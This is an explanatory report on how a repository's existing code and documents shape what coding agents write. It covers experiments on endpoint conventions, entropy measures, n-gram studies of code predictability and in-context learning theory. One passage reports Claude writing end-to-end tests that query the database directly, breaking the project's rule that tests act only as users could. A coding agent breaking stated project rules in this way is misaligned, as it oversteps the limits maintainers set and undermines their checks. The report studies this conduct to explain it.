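# Existing code and documents as an implicit specification for AI models

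## What it means for context to specify behavior

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code in a repository (the collection of files that makes up a software project) over many steps. Developers often use these agents to extend existing software, and their requests tend to be short. The agent has to decide whatever the request leaves out, and the repository's existing code and documents are the obvious place to look for answers. Whether that material works as a specification depends a good deal on what "specification" means.

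Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, start from a small case. A web service keeps track of projects and their tasks. It runs on Flask, a Python library for building such services. A developer asks the agent to add one endpoint, `GET /projects/<id>/tasks/<id>`, an address at which the service returns the details of a single task. That is clear enough as a description of what the code must do, but the agent still has to decide:

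- whether to call a field `project_id` or `projectId`, and a yes/no field `completed` or `is_completed`;
- whether to send the task's identifier as the number 1 or the string "1", and whether to wrap the whole reply in an outer `data` field;
- what to do when the task does not exist: build the standard "404 not found" reply on the spot, or raise a `NotFound` error and let shared code elsewhere turn it into a reply;
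- whether to translate priority codes into labels with a lookup table or a chain of if-statements;
- where to put the new code, since the repository keeps each of its six existing endpoints in a separate file and the one-line request mentions no files.

Zhu and colleagues turned all of these except the file location into six pairs of alternatives and wrote hidden tests that accept either alternative in each pair.

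Gaps like these also occur outside AI. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on an Imperial College London website, points out that programmers rarely audit a library they install. They read a short README and a few function signatures, and assume the rest. With a coding agent, it is the agent that has to guess what the person wants.

### Specifications, precedents and defaults

A specification is whatever determines which outputs count as acceptable for a task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* quotes a sharper definition from the philosopher Raymond Turner: "something is a specification when it is given correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". On his view, a specification can contain exactly the same information as a description, but when the system doesn't match it, people correct the system, whereas they would correct a description.

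This matters for existing code. Suppose all six endpoints return numeric identifiers, and the agent adds a seventh that returns strings. "Every endpoint here returns numbers" was a true description and is now false. If the maintainers shrug and merge the change, the six old endpoints described a habit. If a reviewer sends the change back, they specified something. The files are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from the regularity alone which it was. (Turner grants that this is an idealization. People do revise specifications, for instance when a requirement turns out too costly or fails to capture what the client was after.)

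An implicit specification is one that can be inferred from existing work but that nobody has stated as a rule. It consists of precedents, which are existing pieces of work that show one way to make a choice the new task also requires. For example, if an existing handler (the function that answers an endpoint) returns `task.id` as a number, it is a precedent for the identifier format in a new endpoint. It is also a precedent for how to name a yes/no field only if it contains one.

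A model's default choice is what it does most often when no relevant precedent or instruction is present. To find the defaults, Zhu and colleagues deleted all six endpoint files, kept the data model and the database setup, and ran each of four agents fifteen times on each pair. They counted an option as an agent's default if it appeared in more than half of the runs. For the missing task, the agents built the 404 reply directly in all 60 runs. These defaults still depend on what remains in the repository. The data model stores identifiers as integers, so the agents had some context when they defaulted to returning numbers. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured choices without endpoint examples, not preferences without any context.

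### What a coding agent reads before it writes

Context is everything the model reads before it produces an output: instructions, code, documents and its own earlier steps. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents to see how they assemble context. The model typically gets a system prompt written by the agent's makers and descriptions of the tools it may use. Some agents add a summary of the repository's recent changes. Most also load instruction files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in which developers explain how to work in the repository. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) reports that these instruction files lead agents to run more tests and read more files.

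Existing code is mostly added to the context later and in pieces. The eleven agents search for text and file names, then read what looks relevant. None retrieves code using vector embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning). Aider also gives the model a ranked map of the repository's functions and classes, which by default is about a thousand tokens (words or word fragments) long. During the session, the context also grows to include the agent's own edits and test results. In seven of the eleven systems, a model eventually summarizes the conversation to save space. Claude Code then restores at most five files to the context.

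An agent's context usually includes only part of the repository. A precedent in a file the agent never opened cannot influence its output, even if everyone on the project regards that precedent as the house style. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) tests retrieval separately, measuring whether a search system can rank the files an agent needs to read next, which may not be the files whose wording most resembles the request.

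### Entropy, with one example worked through

Give the same model the same task and the same context repeatedly, and the outputs may still differ. How much they differ is the variation. A common way to put a number on it is entropy, a measure in bits of how evenly a model's probability is spread over the possible choices. For choices with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ the formula is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

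In the missing-task example, suppose that without any precedent a model builds the 404 reply directly with probability 0.99 and raises `NotFound` with probability 0.01. The common choice contributes 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.014 bits, to the entropy, and the rare one contributes 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.066 bits. The total is roughly 0.08 bits, which is close to no variation.

In a repository where every handler raises `NotFound`, the probabilities might instead become 0.01 and 0.99. The model's behavior has reversed, but the entropy is still 0.08 bits because the sum has the same two terms in the other order. An even split would have an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two options.

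These numbers are invented, but Zhu and colleagues measured similar ones. When all six existing endpoints raised `NotFound`, all 60 runs raised it too, compared with none of 60 when there were no existing endpoints. Sixty identical runs do not prove a probability of 1, since a model with a true 0.99 to 0.01 split would produce them a little more than half the time. When only one of the three task files raised the error and everything else built the reply directly, two of the four agents followed the lone example in 8 of 15 runs, a nearly even split with an entropy of almost exactly 1 bit. For those two agents, a small amount of precedent changed a nearly fixed choice into a nearly even one.

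In the runs with existing endpoints, the task description included an instruction to follow the conventions of the existing code but did not list them. The agents therefore had to infer the conventions from the code, but not that they should follow them.

### Narrowing, redirecting and getting what people want

Somebody who says that context "specifies" an output could mean at least three things, and the error-handling example pulls them apart.

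Narrowing is a reduction, caused by context, in how much a model's behavior varies. If context moves a model from a 60–40 split between two options to 99–1 in favor of the same option, the entropy falls from about 0.97 bits to 0.08. A model that starts at 0.08 bits can narrow by at most 0.08 bits, whatever the context.

Context redirects a model when it changes which choice is most likely, whether or not variation falls. In the complete reversal, the existing handlers redirect the model without narrowing its choices at all. An experimenter who recorded only entropy would conclude that the handlers had no effect, even though they had changed nearly every output.

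You can't tell from a model's probabilities whether its output is what people want, and resampling won't reveal it either. Suppose the maintainers decided last month to stop raising `NotFound` but haven't yet rewritten the old handlers. If an agent copies those handlers, the context has changed its behavior, and very consistently, but the result is code that nobody on the project wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for this by placing intention one level above specification. Its example is a customer who wants a phone app that filters out annoying calls. The specification might require a blacklist of call-center numbers and an update every so many days. A program can meet that specification and still let annoying calls through if the blacklist didn't capture what the customer wanted.

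### Programs that differ in text and behave alike

So far every output has fit one of two categories, but real programs are harder to sort. Two runs may produce programs that use different variable names and order their steps differently but still do the same thing. Measuring variation by counting distinct texts would therefore include many differences that a user wouldn't notice.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with the same problem in question answering, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings but the same answer. Their solution, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and then computes the entropy over the groups. For code, the natural grouping is by behavior. No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave alike on every input, so *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty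 Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) instead runs them on a set of test inputs and groups those with identical outputs. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, have a language model judge whether two programs are equivalent. They found that tools for comparing ordinary sentences put most programs into one group, whether or not the programs did the same thing.

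Whether two programs behave the same also depends on where their behavior is observed. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) counts a crash as an outcome and labels it by the type of error. When the two versions of the task handler are called directly, they fall into different groups, because one returns a reply and the other stops with an error. When the request is sent over the web, shared code converts the error into the same 404 reply, so they fall into one group and the entropy is zero. Both results are correct, since the service's users care about the reply and its maintainers care how the code produces it. But many of the choices that precedent might settle matter to maintainers, and grouping by outward behavior removes those differences before entropy is measured.

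Sampling several programs and comparing their behavior works well when the disagreement is about what a program should do, and it gives real cases where the programs agree with each other but don't do what the request asks. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) compares only observable behavior, not coding style. One of its requests asks for a program that deletes "repeating" connections from a graph. That could mean deleting every connection that occurs more than once, or keeping the first occurrence and deleting the rest. An example in the request showed that the first reading was correct. Twenty programs sampled from the model DeepSeek-V3 all behaved alike, for a semantic entropy of zero, but they followed the second reading and failed the example. An earlier tool, ClarifyGPT, flags a request as ambiguous when its entropy is above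 zero, so by that criterion this request was not ambiguous.

Jia and colleagues' tool then added a sentence to the request, telling the model to keep only connections that appear exactly once. The model now consistently wrote the correct program. Entropy was zero both before and after, so the added sentence redirected the outputs without narrowing them, in this case toward what the user wanted. In another of their cases, the request was to swap the case of all letters and replace all vowels. The model read it correctly in 10% of samples and wrongly in the other 90%, an entropy of about 0.47 bits. Inserting the word "Additionally" between the two steps made all samples correct. This change narrowed the outputs, redirected them and brought them into line with the user's intent all at once, which is probably what most people mean when they say that something specifies a program.

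### Three views

People disagree about what specifies an agent's behavior when it adds to existing work. One view is that the existing context does, because an agent reads thousands of lines of code for every few sentences of request. exe.dev's blog post *codebase as prompt* puts it as "Your codebase is the prompt". Another view is that training has already settled most choices before the agent opens a file. This view can draw on *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025), which found that training a model to follow instructions and human preferences cuts the effective number of plausible next tokens by a factor of two to five. A third view is that only stated rules and automatic checks specify anything, because a model that is free to do some part of the job badly cannot be relied on to do it well, as Regehr (2026) argues in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable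 Oracles*.

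## The view that existing code is the specification, and the evidence that software is predictable

Programmers who think that existing code specifies what an agent writes mostly came to that view by watching agents work. Josh Bleecher Snyder describes one such case in *codebase as prompt*, published in January 2026 by exe.dev, a company that sells virtual machines. The company has a large suite of end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole product from the outside. By rule, these tests may do only what a user or administrator could do, and may look only at what a user or administrator could see. Then Claude, Anthropic's model, started writing tests that read the database directly. Bleecher Snyder told it not to, and it fixed them. Later he asked which tests it had modeled the new ones on, and found that those also queried the database. "Claude wasn't being sloppy; it was being consistent,"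 he wrote. He fixed the old tests and closed the loophole in the test infrastructure.

He advises developers who dislike an agent's code to improve the code it learned from instead of correcting the agent. A complaint helps only in the session where it is typed, but every agent that later opens a repaired file will read the better code. Bien, a Java developer, has seen agents copy both good and bad style. They follow clear conventions, but they also add another Manager or Impl class to a codebase already full of them. Willison, a programmer who blogs about his work with agents, uses the effect on purpose by pointing an agent at a second codebase as a reference. In one case the agent worked out the display names for different kinds of blog entry without being given a list, presumably from the database definitions it had read there.

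The database story is decent evidence, but not proof, that the old tests influenced the new ones. Bleecher Snyder relied on Claude's account of what it had copied, and he could check only that the older tests contained queries. His fix also changed two things at once, and closing the loophole might have kept later agents out of the database whatever they had read.

The story is also hard to reconcile with a strict reading of "specification". Bleecher Snyder changed the older tests to fit a rule he already held. By Turner's criterion, that rule was the specification, and the older tests were code that failed to meet it. If the older tests had been the specification, Claude's new tests would have met it and nothing would have needed fixing. Bleecher Snyder's own word, "prompt", fits better, because a prompt can shape what a model writes and still be an inaccurate statement of what its author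 wants.

The remaining claim is about influence, and research on it predates coding agents. From 2012 on, software researchers used models far simpler than today's to measure how well one part of a project predicts the rest.

### N-gram models and cross-entropy

*On the Naturalness of Software* (Hindle, Barr and colleagues, 2012) starts from the conjecture that although languages like Java allow enormous variety, the programs people actually write are mostly simple and repetitive. For example, anyone who has programmed in such a language can guess that `for(i=0;i<10` is almost certainly followed by `;i++) {`. Gabel and Su had already found that, across 6,000 projects, more than half of the code was redundant when compared in sequences of six tokens, where a token is a whole unit of code such as a name, keyword, operator or bracket. Hindle and colleagues wanted to know how predictable the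 next token is, so they borrowed a tool from speech recognition.

An n-gram is a sequence of *n* tokens. An n-gram model predicts each token from the *n* − 1 tokens before it and ignores everything earlier. A trigram model, for example, looks back two tokens, and in its simplest form it gets its probabilities by counting:

$$p(a_3 \mid a_1 a_2) = \frac{\text{count}(a_1 a_2 a_3)}{\text{count}(a_1 a_2 \,*)}$$

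The asterisk stands for any token. If `task` followed by a dot occurs 200 times in the training code, and `id` comes next in 150 of those cases, the model gives `id` a probability of 0.75.

Plain counting gives a probability of zero to any trigram that doesn't occur in the training code. Most don't, because 10,000 distinct tokens can form a trillion trigrams. Researchers therefore "smooth" the counts by shifting a little probability to unseen sequences, sometimes using the counts of shorter sequences.

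To test such a model, they use it to predict code that was not in its training data, and calculate the cross-entropy:

$$H_M(s) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_M(a_i \mid a_1 \dots a_{i-1})$$

Here $s$ is the new text, $n$ is now its length in tokens, and $p_M$ is the probability that the model $M$ gave to each token that came next. The less probable a token was, the more bits it adds to the total. For example, four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 1 and 0.125 would contribute 1, 2, 0 and 3 bits, so the cross-entropy would be the average, 1.5 bits per token.

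Cross-entropy measures how well a model's probabilities fit text that somebody else wrote, whereas the entropy used so far measures how evenly those probabilities are spread. The earlier model that builds the 404 reply directly with probability 0.99 has an entropy of 0.08 bits on that choice in any project. But in a project that always raises `NotFound`, its cross-entropy on that choice is 6.64 bits, because it assigned the right answer a probability of only 0.01.

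### How predictable code is within a project and across projects

Hindle and colleagues collected ten Java projects, including the search library Lucene and the database Cassandra, totaling about 15 million tokens. They added C code from 593 packages of Ubuntu, a version of Linux, sorted into ten categories such as mail and graphics. For English, they used two standard collections, the Brown corpus and texts from Project Gutenberg. They removed the comments from the code, trained each model on 90% of a corpus's lines, tested it on the other 10%, and averaged the results over ten such splits.

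The cross-entropy of English was about 10 bits per token when the model ignored context, and a little under 8 bits with the longest contexts. Java's cross-entropy fell quickly as the context grew to two or three preceding tokens and then leveled off, typically between 3 and 4 bits, though in some cases it fell below 2. Eight bits is equivalent to choosing among 256 equally likely tokens, and 3 to 4 bits to choosing among 8 to 16. If each project had used all its distinct tokens equally often and in random order, the cross-entropy would have been 13 to 17 bits.

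Hindle and colleagues worried that code might be predictable only because Java has a simpler grammar than English. If so, a model trained on one Java project should predict other Java projects as well as it predicts that one. So they trained a trigram model on each project and tested it on the other nine. Every project, even the smallest at about 62,000 lines, was more predictable from its own code than from any other project's. Similarly, the Ubuntu packages shared more regularity within a category than across categories.

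In a comparison of 28 language models built from Microsoft Office code, models specific to one developer or one application did better than models of the entire codebase, while the period in which the code was written had little to no effect. This counts slightly against the idea of a single house style. If each developer's code is most predictable from their own code, a large repository contains several sets of precedents, and the conventions an agent picks up may depend on whose files it opens.

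Hindle and colleagues also used their model to improve code completion in Eclipse, a program for writing Java. Eclipse already suggested the next token by working out which ones the language's rules allowed. They added suggestions from a trigram model of the project and tested the combination on 200 files, from five projects, that they had kept out of the training data. For tokens of up to six characters, the combination made 33% to 67% more correct suggestions than Eclipse alone. For longer tokens, it made 3% to 16% more. About half of the model's correct suggestions were project-specific tokens rather than Java keywords, so it was predicting more than Java's grammar.

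However, part of the gap between projects comes from vocabulary. Cassandra's class names don't appear in Lucene, so a model trained on Lucene gives them very little probability. Learning that a project has a class called `Task` helps predict its code, but doesn't determine any of the choices in the Flask example. The trigram comparison doesn't separate the effect of a project's names from the effect of its coding habits.

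### Repetition close by

Hindle and colleagues treated each project as one long text, but a repeated sequence often clusters in a few files. *On the localness of software* (Tu, Su and Devanbu, ACM SIGSOFT FSE 2014) addresses this clustering by combining an ordinary n-gram model, trained on a large body of code, with a cache. The cache is a second set of counts, taken only from code near the token being predicted.

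The weight on each part depends on how much nearby evidence there is. As *On the “naturalness” of buggy code* (2016) explains it, the global probability dominates when the preceding tokens occur only a few times in the cache, and the local one dominates when they occur often. A formula that behaves this way is

$$p(a \mid h) = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + H}\, p_{\text{global}}(a \mid h) + \frac{H}{\gamma + H}\, p_{\text{cache}}(a \mid h)$$

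where $h$ is the preceding tokens, $H$ is the number of times they occur in the cache, and $\gamma$ is a constant that sets how much local evidence it takes to outweigh the global model.

Suppose that a handler has just checked whether a task is missing, with the line `if task is None:`, and that the next token must be either `return`, to build the reply on the spot, or `raise`. In the global model, `raise` has a probability of 0.10. In the nearby code the same preceding tokens occur four times, and `raise` follows in three of them, so the cache gives it 0.75. With $\gamma = 1$, the cache gets a weight of 4/5 and the global model 1/5:

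$$0.2 \times 0.10 + 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.62$$

If the programmer writes `raise`, encoding it now takes 0.69 bits instead of 3.32. With no nearby examples, $H$ is zero and the formula returns the global probability as the default.

In this invented example, adding the cache changed the split between the two options from 90–10 to 62–38 and raised the entropy from 0.47 to 0.96 bits. The nearby code made the prediction much better, but it also made the model's own choice far more variable. In this report's terms, it redirected the model without narrowing anything. A lower cross-entropy, which all these studies report as success, therefore doesn't by itself show whether repeated runs would agree.

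Tu and colleagues found that, on real code, adding the cache to a plain n-gram model greatly improved both its cross-entropy and the accuracy of its suggestions. The suggestions were about as accurate as those of a leading model that also used information about the code's meaning, though the cache needs only code split into tokens. Hellendoorn and Devanbu (2017) argued that "nearby" code has layers, because programmers coin names inside a scope, such as a class, and the code that uses those names repeats mainly inside the same scope. They proposed nested models, in which what a model learns from an outer scope is available in the scopes within it. These models have to adapt quickly as a programmer moves around the project.

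This research gives some support to Bleecher Snyder's advice to ask what the coding agent saw. A count of precedents across a whole project can be a poor guide to the code in one part of it. Three old tests that query the database may matter a great deal in the directory where the next test goes, even if they matter little in the suite as a whole.

### From prediction to advice about style

A tool can use a model that predicts a project's code to suggest changes to that code. For a variable named `projectId`, the tool can substitute other names one at a time and use the model to compare how probable each version is, given the rest of the project. If `project_id` is much more probable, the tool can suggest renaming the variable. The same method works for whitespace if the model treats spaces and line breaks as tokens.

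This is the idea behind NATURALIZE, a tool that Allamanis, Barr, Bird and Sutton presented at the same 2014 conference. It learns a project's naming and formatting conventions from the code, so nobody has to write them down first. Allamanis's doctoral dissertation, *Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (2016), presents a family of models that do this. He argues that conventions matter in practice because developers spend most of their time maintaining software, and uniform code is easier to read and maintain.

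NATURALIZE comes closer than Hindle's work to treating existing code as a specification, because it counts a mismatch against the new code. That fits Turner's definition fairly well, at least if developers accept the corrections. But Allamanis's models learn from code "written in a mostly conventional style", and frequency is a good stand-in for what the developers intend only where most of the code follows the convention. If the old files are out of date, like the `NotFound` handlers that the maintainers had abandoned but not yet rewritten, the same procedure would recommend the old style.

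### How much of the predictability is punctuation

The most serious objection to this evidence is that much of what n-gram models predict is trivial. In Java, an opening bracket always follows `while` because the syntax requires it. A model can predict the bracket without having learned anything about the project or its developers, but the correct prediction still lowers the average number of bits per token.

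Rahman, Palani and Rigby (2019) repeated Hindle's study in *Natural Software Revisited* to find out how much this matters. Rahman's master's thesis, *Analyzing the Predictability of Source Code* (2018), describes the work in detail. The researchers took 134 open-source projects in seven programming languages, with more than 20 million tokens per language, and first reproduced the original pattern. Then they deleted what they called syntax tokens: separators such as brackets and semicolons, keywords such as `if`, and operators such as the plus sign. The table shows how common these tokens were and how much cross-entropy rose after their removal.

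| Language | Syntax tokens, share of all tokens | Rise in cross-entropy, 3-grams | Rise in cross-entropy, 10-grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| C# | 61% | 78% | 91% |
| JavaScript | 61% | 35% | 34% |
| C | 60% | 81% | 93% |
| Java | 59% | 90% | 101% |
| Scala | 54% | 13% | 11% |
| Python | 53% | 82% | 91% |
| Ruby | 41% | 43% | 46% |

In Java, separators alone made up 44% of all tokens. An autocomplete tool built on such a model would often suggest a semicolon when the programmer wanted a method name.

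Some of the rise, though, comes from removing easily predicted tokens from the average. If the removed Java tokens had been perfectly predictable, removing them would have raised the average bits per token by about 145%, even with the remaining tokens no harder to predict. The actual rise was 101%. At about twice the original average, the 41% of tokens that remain account for roughly 82% of the original bits. This comparison is rough because the second model also could not use the brackets and keywords as clues, but it suggests that most of the unpredictability in Java was already in the remaining tokens.

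How much more predictable code is than English depends on which tokens are counted and which English is used. With syntax tokens included and long contexts, Rahman and colleagues found that English from Project Gutenberg took 2.9 times as many bits per token as Java. The ratio fell to 1.5 after they removed syntax from the code and common function words from the English. They also questioned whether Gutenberg was a fair comparison, since it ranges from Saint Augustine to Oscar Wilde, while the code is all in one language and for one kind of reader. So they took the English from 200,000 answers on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. It needed only 10% to 20% more bits per token than Java without its syntax, so English about programming seems to be nearly as repetitive as the code itself.

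Rahman and colleagues report that code still has a slight advantage in predictability. A separate comparison of Java and English removed the closed-vocabulary words, the small and fairly fixed set tied to a language's grammar, and still found a difference in the open-ended words that carry content. Syntax therefore explains much of the original gap, and something about how people write code explains the rest.

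For the question of what guides a coding agent, the comparison with English matters less than the finding that projects are most predictable from their own code, which Rahman also criticizes. Hindle and colleagues used the cross-project test to argue that the regularity was not an artifact of Java's syntax. Rahman replies that every project in the test was written in Java, so the test never controlled for syntax.

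He's right about the overall level of cross-entropy. Shared syntax lowers it for every project, and comparing Java projects with each other can't show by how much. But a rule that all Java programs obey can't easily explain why Lucene's code predicts Lucene better than Cassandra's code does. That difference must come mostly from things that vary between projects, such as names, libraries and habits. Rahman's results weaken the claim that code is vastly more predictable than English, but do little to weaken the claim that each project has its own regularities.

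### Which regularities belong to a project

Rahman and colleagues also looked at what remained predictable without the syntax. The clearest case was programming interfaces (APIs), the ready-made functions and classes that a library offers. To study these, they kept only the names from Java's standard library. General Java code without syntax took about 30% more bits than this library code for sequences of two or more tokens. Stack Overflow English took 30% to 60% more. Their explanation is that programmers open and close a file in the same way at a bank or a hospital, while a class called `BankAccount` appears only in the bank's software.

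Patterns shared across codebases help autocomplete tools, but they give little support to the view that a particular codebase acts as the prompt. If everybody uses a file library in the same way, a model could have learned the pattern from other repositories. Evidence for a particular codebase's influence would have to come from patterns that differ between codebases, which are harder to predict from general knowledge.

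N-grams may also miss some of the regularities that matter most to maintainers. For example, the calls that open and close a file belong together but can be many lines apart, with different code between them each time. Rahman and colleagues turned Java methods into graphs to capture such patterns. The nodes are mainly method calls and control structures such as loops, and the edges show how data and control pass between them. In the database Neo4j, four pieces of code that loop over a table of keys and values became the same four-node graph, although each was at least 30 tokens long and no n-gram model would have matched them. Across the Java projects, the most common 20% of four-node graphs accounted for 72% of all uses, compared with 51% for the most common 20% of four-token sequences.

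One pattern of this kind is whether a handler builds its own 404 reply or raises an error for shared code to convert. It concerns how parts of a program connect, and any run of three tokens shows only a small part of it. The n-gram studies probably understate how regular projects are in the ways maintainers care about.

### Predictable code and wanted code

All of these researchers scored their models against code people had already written. The Eclipse experiment counted a suggestion as correct if it matched the next token in the file, whether or not that token was a good choice. By that measure, a model that predicted another database query in the exe.dev test suite would have scored well. Predictability is somewhat related to quality, since buggy code tends to be less predictable, as Rahman notes from earlier work. But Bleecher Snyder's tests were unwanted because they followed a pattern.

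Predicting from a project's code is also different from being bound by it. The n-gram models had only their counts, so they could only follow the code they were trained on. A current language model has also learned patterns from an enormous amount of other code, and it has a request to satisfy. In the cache formula, whoever picks $\gamma$ decides how much nearby code it takes to override the global model, but nobody sets such a constant for Claude. Experiments are needed to find how much weight a coding agent gives to the files around it, and the answer could differ from one coding choice to the next.

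Averages can also hide the choices that a short request leaves open. A codebase can look highly predictable on average yet contain no guidance on how an agent should report a missing task. Suppose that a handler is 60 tokens long and averages 3 bits per token, or 180 bits in total. In the worked example, nearby precedent reduced the surprisal of `raise` from 3.32 bits to 0.69. That difference of 2.6 bits is only about 1.5% of the total, but it reflects a complete change in the error-handling style the model favors.

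## How a model infers a rule from its context

A large language model's predictions shift toward patterns in its context with no change to its weights, even though, unlike the cache model, it has no explicit setting for how much nearby code should count. Researchers call this in-context learning. One influential explanation is that a model learns during training what many kinds of text look like, then uses the context as evidence of which kind it is continuing. If that's right, existing code can act as a specification by making one convention much more probable than the alternatives.

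### Text from a hidden concept

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) uses a simplified account of text in which each document has a hidden concept that governs how one token follows another. Wikipedia biographies, for example, tend to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. The concept never appears in the text, so a model has to infer it from the earlier sentences to predict the next token well.

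A prompt made of examples exploits this ability. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish", although nobody explicitly trained it to learn from lists of examples. On Xie and colleagues' account, the prediction is an average over concepts:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\theta} p(\text{output} \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})$$

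Each concept $\theta$ makes its own prediction, and its weight is its probability given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, that weight is proportional to how common the concept was in training (its prior probability) times how probable the prompt would be under it. Let $\theta^*$ be the concept that actually lies behind the examples. After $n$ examples, the weight of a rival concept relative to $\theta^*$ is

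$$\frac{p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})}{p(\theta^* \mid \text{prompt})} = \frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta^*)}\; e^{\,n\, r_n(\theta)}, \qquad r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \log \frac{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)}{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta^*)}$$

Here $r_n$ is the average evidence per example for the rival. If it converges to a negative number, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially, however much more weight it started with. Nearly all the weight ends up on $\theta^*$, and the model predicts as though someone had stated the rule.

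Xie and colleagues prove that this happens if the right concept is distinguishable from every other one. The difficulty is that a prompt is strange text. No ordinary biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so every boundary between examples adds some misleading evidence. The useful evidence comes from the tokens inside each example, and has to be larger:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} KL_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) \;>\; \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

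The left side adds up the evidence from the $k$ tokens of an example. Each term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how strongly a token favors the right concept over a rival concept on average. The right side bounds the error from starting each example afresh and from the separators between examples. Longer examples help because only the left side grows with example length. Both the input text and the answers contribute evidence. When a rival concept is too similar to distinguish from the right one, it also makes similar predictions, and the extra error still falls roughly in proportion to $1/k$.

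The theorem assumes that the model has learned the training distribution exactly and that this distribution included the right concept. It also describes the limit of infinitely many examples. A repository with six endpoints is far from that limit, so for a coding agent, how fast the weights change matters as much as the values they eventually reach.

### Tests on synthetic text

Nobody knows which concepts underlie a real training set, so Xie and colleagues built a small artificial one called GINC. Each of its five concepts is a hidden Markov model, a system that moves randomly between unseen states and emits a token from each. The researchers generated 1,000 documents totaling about 10 million tokens, trained small networks on them, and tested the networks on prompts with up to 64 examples.

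Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples, as the theory predicts. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples of ten tokens each, a 4-layer Transformer reached 60%, a 12-layer one 81% and a 16-layer one 85%. The two larger networks predicted ordinary GINC text equally well, so the theory doesn't explain their difference in accuracy.

In-context learning failed when the training text came from a single concept, when its transitions were random, and when the prompts came from concepts absent from training. The last failure is a problem for house styles, because a convention unlike anything in the training data would have no prior weight for the examples to increase. Xie and colleagues suggest, however, that a large model might still handle some new concepts by recombining familiar parts. The choice in the Flask example is also between two ordinary ways to report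 a missing task, both of which a model has presumably seen many times.

GINC networks are tiny, but full-size language models now provide similar evidence. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. They then calculated the correct probabilities of the hidden states at each token, given the sequence so far, and tried to estimate those probabilities from the language models' internal activations with a linear formula. The best formulas accounted for 83% to 99% of the variance. The language models therefore carry the information a Bayesian predictor would need, but this doesn't by itself prove that their predictions depend on it.

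### A worked example with two house styles

Suppose a model can handle the missing-task case in two styles. In its default style, a handler builds the 404 reply on the spot. In the repository's style, it raises `NotFound`. Before reading any handlers, the model gives the repository's style odds of 1 to 99, a probability of 0.01. Each existing handler that raises the error multiplies those odds by 3. The factor is modest because projects that usually build the reply directly occasionally have a handler that raises the error too. For simplicity, assume that the probability of the repository's style is also the probability that the model's new handler raises the error.

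| Examples read | Odds for the repository's style | Probability | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 3 to 99 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 9 to 99 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 27 to 99 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 81 to 99 | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 243 to 99 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 729 to 99 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 7 | 2,187 to 99 | 0.96 | 0.26 |

Every example here is evidence for the same style, but the first four make the model's behavior more variable. Even after seven examples, when the model follows the repository 96% of the time, its entropy is about three times the original 0.08 bits. It takes nine examples to bring the entropy below that starting value.

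Evidence against a model's strong default has to weaken that default before it can establish an alternative, and in the meantime the model's choices become less predictable. If the old handlers had agreed with the default, a single example would have cut the entropy from 0.08 to 0.03 bits, and more examples would have cut it further. So whether a few precedents narrow a model's choices depends on what the model would have done without them. An experimenter who compared no examples with five would correctly conclude that the repository's code had made the model erratic, but the code would also have changed the model's most likely choice to the one the repository uses.

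Two of the four agents in the Flask experiment split almost evenly when only one file raised the error, much as a model partway down this table would. But that repository also contained handlers that set the opposite precedent, and the table doesn't cover mixed precedent, which is a harder case.

### What models take from examples

The worked example rests on the assumption that a model's output is influenced by how earlier cases were resolved. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found surprisingly little evidence of this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They tested six language models, the largest being GPT-3, with two prediction methods each. A typical prompt contained 16 examples of a task such as sentiment analysis, each with a piece of text followed by its label. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones, scores usually fell by no more than five percentage points.

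Other changes lowered performance more. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points with the method that predicts the label directly. Taking the example texts from an unrelated source lowered them by 3 to 16 points for several of the models. The examples apparently helped mainly by showing which answers were possible and what the inputs looked like.

This is compatible with Xie and colleagues' theory, in which inputs and format also count as evidence. A model can recognize sentiment analysis from the reviews alone and then rely on what it learned in training about which reviews are positive. But this counts against the idea that context specifies an output. By the same logic, an agent might learn from six existing handlers only that it is writing a Flask endpoint, and still report a missing task in its default way.

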